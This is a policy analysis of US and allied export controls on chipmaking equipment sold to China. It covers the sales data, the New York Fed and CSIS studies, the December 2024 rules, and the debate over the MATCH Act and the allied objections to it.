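In fiscal 2024, Chinese companies that Washington had already restricted bought $2.98 billion of equipment from ASML, $1.23 billion from Tokyo Electron and $786 million from the three US firms. Excluding ASML, Tokyo Electron had 61 percent of these sales, compared with about 19 percent of sales to all other Chinese customers, by the estimates above.

If Tokyo Electron had won the same 19 percent from restricted buyers, it would have sold them about $850 million less. That is roughly what it gained among these buyers from the gap between US and allied controls, and it equals about 4 percent of the US firms' estimated sales to China. The gain could be smaller, since Tokyo Electron also makes machines that coat wafers for lithography, which Applied Materials does not. But US firms may have lost more than Tokyo Electron gained, because Chinese toolmakers probably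 took some of the orders.

In another of the committee's comparisons, Lam and KLA got 20 percent of their worldwide revenue in 2024 from Chinese companies that were on US lists by February 2025, and ASML and Tokyo Electron got 19 percent. When the committee counted only companies already listed at the time of the sale, the figures were 2 percent for the two US firms and 9 percent for the two allied ones. The buyers themselves probably don't explain the difference, because US and allied toolmakers depended on them about equally and the gap opened once Washington restricted them.

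Some of the lists used here restrict investment and don't require export licences, so US firms were allowed to make some of these sales. The allied advantage may also have narrowed. Partial data for early 2025 suggest that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted buyers fell below their 2024 level, though they remained higher than in 2022.

### The New York Fed study

Reinsch and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that covers a wider range of industries, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024). It compares US companies whose Chinese customers were put on US export-control lists with US exporters to China whose customers were not. The researchers matched firms by industry and size and followed them from three years before the listing to three years after. Their accounting data cover 692 firms from 2007 to 2022, and 125 of those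 firms had a customer put on a list.

The study reports that the affected firms' revenue fell by 8.6 percent relative to the comparison group, but the correct figure appears to be 8.0 percent. The estimate is −0.083 on a logarithmic scale, and only an increase of 0.083 would convert to 8.6 percent. A similar error has a larger effect on the figure for new Chinese customers, where the study reports a drop of 60 to 68 percent but its estimates imply about 40 percent. The February 2025 revision, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, repeats these figures.

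Crosignani and colleagues also found that affected firms did not replace their lost Chinese customers with new ones elsewhere within three years. This seems to contradict the toolmakers' view that demand moves to another country, but the study counts customers. A large toolmaker already supplies most of the world's big chipmakers, so it can sell more to a Taiwanese fab without gaining a new customer.

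The study gives some support to the idea that foreign rivals benefit. Companies in allied countries that already supplied the restricted Chinese firms saw their revenue rise by about 14 to 17 percent. For all suppliers outside the United States, the increase was only 3 to 5 percent and statistically weak. Profits did not clearly change in either group. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the allied effect is stronger because allied companies make products more similar to American ones.

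But these figures measure the suppliers' total revenue, so they do not show that the extra money came from the restricted buyers, or that US firms would otherwise have earned it. ASML, the study's main example of substitution, is a poor one for the reason already given. The study's sample also covers many industries and ends too early to capture much of the effect of the October 2022 rules. The 8 percent loss is good evidence that export controls hurt the average affected supplier, but it should not be applied to Lam or Applied Materials.

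### After the 2024 peak

China's share of US toolmakers' revenue began to fall in late 2024. In the last three months of that year, Lam's revenue from China was $1.4 billion, down 10 percent from a year earlier, and China's share of the company's total had fallen from 40 to 31 percent, according to Fortune (2025). Most of the drop in share came from growth in Lam's revenue outside China, which the figures imply rose by about a third. That growth alone would have cut China's share to 33 percent.

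Applied Materials got 36 percent of its revenue from China in fiscal 2024. Invezz's *Applied Materials decline after $710M revenue hit from US export restrictions* put the share at roughly 30 percent for most of the following year, and *Applied Materials Take Big Hit from Curbs to China Exports* later put it in the mid-20s. The company expected new US restrictions to cost it $600 million in 2026, assuming the rules stayed in force.

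The legal restrictions alone may explain much of Applied Materials' decline in China. The company estimates that the part of the Chinese market closed to it rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent in fiscal 2025. If the market had stayed the same size and the company had kept its share of the part still open to it, its Chinese revenue would have fallen by at least 11 percent. China's share of the company's revenue fell from 36 to 30 percent, which would mean a fall of about 17 percent in Chinese revenue if total revenue was flat. On these assumptions, distrust, Chinese competition and everything else would account for at most about a third of the decline.

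ASML's Chinese business also shrank, and the design-out of US tools cannot explain that decline. TrendForce reported that China provided 47 percent of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2024, and that the company expected this share to drop to about 20 percent in 2025. It was 24 percent in the first quarter of 2025, according to the House committee. Late deliveries and early buying had inflated the 2024 figure, and they probably inflated US firms' figures too.

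China's imports of chipmaking tools still grew slightly in 2025, however, so demand for foreign tools did not collapse. If US firms' sales to China fell that year, other foreign suppliers must have sold more, but Japan's share of imports barely changed, so a large shift to Japanese suppliers is unlikely.

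## What the papers recommended and how governments responded

It is unclear from the available sales data how much business US toolmakers lost to allied rivals. Reinsch and colleagues want the US government to measure the loss before deciding how to respond. Allen's recommendations hardly depend on the size of the loss, because he starts from what the Chinese government wants and pays less attention to which companies win orders.

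### Allen's case against half measures

In his November 2024 CSIS paper, Allen first argues that China wanted to stop depending on foreign chipmaking tools long before the United States restricted them. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology and launched "mega projects" to pursue it. A 2015 roadmap called for Chinese firms to supply half the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips before 2020, and for China to make its own immersion lithography machines before 2025 and extreme ultraviolet ones before 2030. Allen dates the modern US controls to the April 2018 ban on ZTE, so they cannot have prompted either plan.

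Allen also cites two industries to which the United States did not apply export controls. It never restricted equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. Tesla helped build up Chinese suppliers for its Shanghai factory, and those suppliers now serve its competitors too. These examples weaken the argument that China will stay dependent on foreign suppliers as long as they keep selling to it, though Allen doesn't claim that export controls would have held back either industry.

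The memory maker YMTC's campaign to remove US technology is a harder case to explain this way, because it followed that ban. Allen himself treats it as evidence that US controls made Chinese companies want domestic tools more. US policy therefore did affect how hard China pursued domestic tools, even if the ambition was older.

Allen's next premise is that no change in US or allied policy would now persuade China to give up. That is probably true, but critics of the controls can accept it and still worry that the controls could make China spend more and act with more urgency. Allen suggests that Chinese effort was already close to its limit. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast after 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021, which doesn't look like a boom set off by the October 2022 rules. He admits that the slowdown could also have occurred because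 Chinese fabs were stockpiling foreign tools, so demand for domestic ones grew more slowly for a while. In that case the boom may only have been delayed. The figures also leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which don't disclose their spending.

Allen then argues that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy and comparatively few of its strategic benefits. The drawbacks he lists are that US firms move production abroad, Chinese buyers turn to other foreign suppliers, and China invests more in its own suppliers. He documents the first with his comparison of US firms' sales in China and US exports, but he offers no figures for the second.

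This premise alone would justify scrapping the controls as much as strengthening them. Allen rejects scrapping them because he thinks China would keep replacing US tools anyway. He concludes that Washington and its allies should make self-reliance as expensive and complicated for China as they can. He doesn't list specific rule changes, but he warns that controls encourage offshoring unless Washington strictly enforces the foreign direct product rule or the US persons rule. This implies that the controls should reach production abroad.

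### The nuclear submarine comparison

Allen uses a thought experiment to answer critics of export controls, who often argue that Chinese revenue pays for US research and that bans push China to invest in rivals. In it, the United States lets China buy as many nuclear submarines as US firms can build. By the critics' reasoning, this would extend the US lead, since American firms would earn more and China would invest less in its own. Allen thinks China would instead reverse engineer the submarines and keep funding its own industry, because it would never trust the offer to last.

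Buying foreign products doesn't oblige Beijing to stop supporting domestic ones. It funded the toolmakers Naura and AMEC while Chinese fabs could still buy most US tools. The comparison also applies to extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which have one supplier and are very important for making advanced chips.

The submarine comparison is a poor fit for tools used to make legacy chips. A submarine is a weapon, whereas a 28-nanometre production line mostly makes ordinary commercial chips. If Lam Research refuses to sell an etching tool for that line, the fab can try Tokyo Electron or a Chinese firm, so Lam may lose the sale without denying China the tool. Revenue also matters more for toolmakers, because they fund much of their research from sales and China buys a large share of their products. The US government has long treated older tools differently. Allen cites a 2002 policy review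 that explicitly favoured selling them to China, and he notes that neither the first Trump administration nor the Biden administration abandoned that approach.

Many tools serve both legacy and advanced lines, though. Allen's December 2024 CSIS analysis quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which accused SMIC of ordering equipment for older lines and using it for advanced production. Allen's comparison is more persuasive for tools that a buyer can divert this way than for tools useful only in old processes.

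### A survey, then a bargain with allies

Reinsch and colleagues want the Commerce Department to survey US toolmakers on how many Chinese tenders they win against Chinese and third-country suppliers, and whether Chinese fabs are replacing older US tools that the controls do not target. The second question is probably more useful because it would help separate the effects of distrust of US suppliers from those of the controls themselves. Companies have worried about confidentiality in past Commerce surveys, and a US firm that loses a tender may not always know who won it.

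If the survey found serious harm, the department could extend the foreign direct product rule and the de minimis rule to more foreign tools. Reinsch and colleagues think this could limit substitution, but it would also anger allies and give allied toolmakers another reason to remove US technology and staff. Washington could instead cut its rules back to the requirements of multilateral agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control pact among several dozen countries. Reinsch and colleagues consider that politically very unlikely on its own, and they doubt it would win back Chinese buyers who have stopped trusting US firms.

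Reinsch and colleagues prefer to persuade allies to tighten their controls, using both pressure and rewards such as shared intelligence or economic opportunities. Appeals to common security had not worked, partly because European governments see China as less of a threat. Reinsch and colleagues therefore expect that Washington would have to make concessions. It could loosen its rules on memory chips and on 14- and 16-nanometre logic chips, which the industry rarely considers advanced, while allies adopted matching controls on tools for newer chips.

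This recommendation addresses an obstacle to a full agreement with Japan and the Netherlands, since talks reportedly broke down over memory and mature logic chips. Adopting it would probably also reopen part of the Chinese market to Applied Materials, which helped fund the paper.

Reinsch and colleagues also suggest returning to a "sliding scale", under which China may buy better tools over time but always stays some years behind the leading edge. They hope this would assure Chinese buyers that Washington doesn't want to end the whole trade. That hope is hard to reconcile with their own doubts about trust. If repealing some of the rules might not bring buyers back, a promise to be lenient in future seems unlikely to do so.

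Reinsch and colleagues agree with Allen that relaxing the controls would not fully reverse China's move away from US tools, and that the controls cause US toolmakers to lose sales to other foreign suppliers, a loss allies don't share. They also accept strict limits on extreme ultraviolet machines. But they would accept narrower controls in return for allied participation, while Allen thinks partial controls have most of the drawbacks of broad ones. The choice between these positions depends largely on whether Chinese fabs would keep buying US legacy tools if they expected the sales to stay legal. Allen's evidence is mainly about the Chinese state, and fabs have often ignored the state's targets when foreign tools were better.

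### The December 2024 rules

On 2 December 2024, the Biden administration greatly extended the reach of US export controls abroad. Reinsch and colleagues had already described the plan in a paper published 13 days earlier, so the administration was not responding to them.

Under the newly expanded foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made chipmaking tool may fall under US controls if it contains even one chip made with US equipment, as practically every chip in the world is. As Allen explains in the CSIS analysis, the rule could in theory cover a tool that a Chinese company built entirely with Chinese chips. Exporters must treat the presence of any chip in a tool as a warning sign and resolve it before they ship.

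The rule has two versions. One covers advanced tools going anywhere in China, including etching, deposition and lithography machines. The other covers a much longer list of tools going to certain Chinese fabs and companies on the Entity List. Washington added 140 organisations to the Entity List at the same time.

Replacing American parts with Japanese ones is no longer enough to escape US law. The controls also address the offshoring that Allen had documented, so a US firm cannot avoid them by building a tool in Malaysia and selling it through a Malaysian distributor.

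The US rules do much less about Japanese and Dutch competition. Washington exempted tools exported from countries with equivalent controls, which it defined as listing the same item and applying the same policy to licence applications. It also exempted 33 countries, including Japan and most EU members, from certain restrictions on chipmaking tools. South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia are not among the 33, although Reinsch and colleagues had expected South Korea to be exempt.

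Allen presents the exemption as a reward for allies that adopt their own controls and an incentive for South Korea to do the same. It also spared Washington a confrontation with two governments whose help it needed. But if Japan had declined to adopt a presumption of denial, as Reuters reported in 2023, the definition of equivalence was generous to Japan. Tokyo Electron could still ship some tools from Japan that Lam could not ship from anywhere, but it could not ship them from a factory in Singapore, because the exemption applies only to exports from a qualifying country. Allen thinks this limit also gave ASML less reason to carry out its early 2024 threat to move out of the Netherlands.

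Allied resistance may also have helped keep CXMT, China's leading maker of short-term memory chips, off the US Entity List. Washington did not list the company even though its capacity grew from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. Allen cites an unconfirmed DIGITIMES report that Japan argued forcefully against the listing, and suggests that Japan may have said it would keep approving sales to CXMT regardless. If so, the prospect of losing orders to Japanese firms helped persuade Washington to let US firms keep selling to CXMT.

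Allen mainly criticizes the rules for coming too late, after Chinese companies had time to stockpile. He would prefer simpler rules that Washington updates quickly and often.

### What Allen and Goldston asked of allies

In March 2025, Allen and Goldston examined what allied governments could do themselves. They argue that effective export controls require legal authority, enforcement staff and funding, and political will. The recommendations are mainly about using existing legal authority, because allies have most of what they need.

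The proposal that would most affect servicing is for allies to bar their citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China. Allen and Goldston think that EU countries could do this under existing powers and that not doing so is a political choice. Allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing powers to impose restrictions they had previously thought would need new laws.

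Allen and Goldston also recommend controls specific to China for AI chips and related technologies, because Chinese military buyers can hide behind commercial companies. They want each ally to create its own version of the foreign direct product rule, through new legislation if necessary.

The remaining proposals concern enforcement, in the United States as well as abroad. Allen and Goldston want penalties large enough to deter violations, possibly including prison for individuals. In November 2024 the Commerce Department fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000, about 3 percent of the shipments' value, for shipping to a company on the Entity List. Allen and Goldston also want governments to spend more on licensing and enforcement. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau had $222.4 million in fiscal 2024, nearly twice what Germany planned to give its equivalent the following year.

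The programme's weak point is the political will of allied governments. Former US officials say these governments see no national or common security reason for the controls. Allen and Goldston think Washington must persuade them, but Reinsch and colleagues doubt persuasion is enough and would offer concessions.

### The MATCH Act

CSIS researchers have continued to use both papers. Allen repeated much of his argument, including the submarine comparison, in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on 2 December 2025. He also listed the 2024 paper there among his earlier criticisms of how Washington had carried out the controls. A later CSIS commentary quotes Reinsch and colleagues on design-out. These citations all come from one think tank and don't show that either paper changed government policy.

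Senator Pete Ricketts, who chaired Allen's hearing, sponsored the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the Senate, and Representative Michael Baumgartner sponsored the House version. Both are Republicans, but the co-sponsors include Democrats such as Senator Chuck Schumer, according to *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by With Honor, a political group that supports veterans in Congress.

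The bill would restrict Chinese purchases of immersion lithography machines and support for those already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). These machines need constant servicing by the engineers who build them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that ending this servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

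The bill would give allies 150 days to align their controls with those of the US. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their equipment, according to *Roundup* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The bill would combine pressure on allies with wider US controls abroad, both options in the Reinsch paper. It would also require a step that Washington avoided in 2024, when it exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

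According to *Tech*, a July 2026 news item from Senator Banks's office, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version of the bill with bipartisan support, and senators planned to add the bill to the annual defence bill. In August, conservative groups urged House leaders to keep it in the defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips, but Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three.

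On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including the chip measures in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, quoting Politico). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Negotiators had also softened the servicing provision so that companies such as ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted tools in China. An earlier version would have banned such work. As of 4 December, the MATCH Act was not law, and congressional leaders had not yet released the final defence bill.

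The bill's effect on competition would depend on which allied tools it covered. Faisal writes that it would restrict Tokyo Electron's equipment as well as ASML's. Limits on Tokyo Electron's tools could help Lam and Applied Materials compete for orders they can lawfully fill, but limits on ASML's would not, because ASML has no US rival. Limits on ASML's tools might also reduce US sales, since a Chinese fab that cannot get lithography machines has less use for American etching tools.

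The 150-day period could also lead Chinese buyers to stockpile tools again, as they did before the Japanese and Dutch controls of 2023. This time they have had months of warning from Congress.

### Objections from the Netherlands, the EU and China

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may export. Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies, Xinhua reported. He said the government's priority was to get the MATCH Act out of the defence bill, because attaching it to that bill had made it much more likely to pass soon. Ten Dutch lawmakers submitted a motion asking their government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the act's extraterritorial provisions.

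The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, voiced serious concerns about the bill on 30 November. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise" shortly before a technology summit on 2 December. People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in publicising quarrels between Washington and its allies, reports both statements in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). EconoTimes also reports the Dutch opposition.

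When senators moved in July to add the bill and the two AI-chip measures to the defence legislation, China had also objected (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). All these governments were objecting to proposed legislation, not responding to the CSIS papers.

The Netherlands also has a large commercial stake. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year. If the $9 billion is an annual figure, it would equal at least all of ASML's sales to China unless the company's total sales exceed $45 billion, so it is best read as a worst case.

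ASML argues that a cutoff would speed up the development of Chinese tools, according to a DIGITIMES report cited in ifeng's *US Plans Tighter Chip Equipment Exports to China, Dutch Parliament Backs ASML* (2026). Reinsch and colleagues make a similar argument about US controls, and ASML has a financial reason to make it. The risk is probably less immediate in lithography, where Chinese firms sell very little, than in etching and deposition, where a fab that lost its Japanese supplier could more easily turn to a Chinese one.
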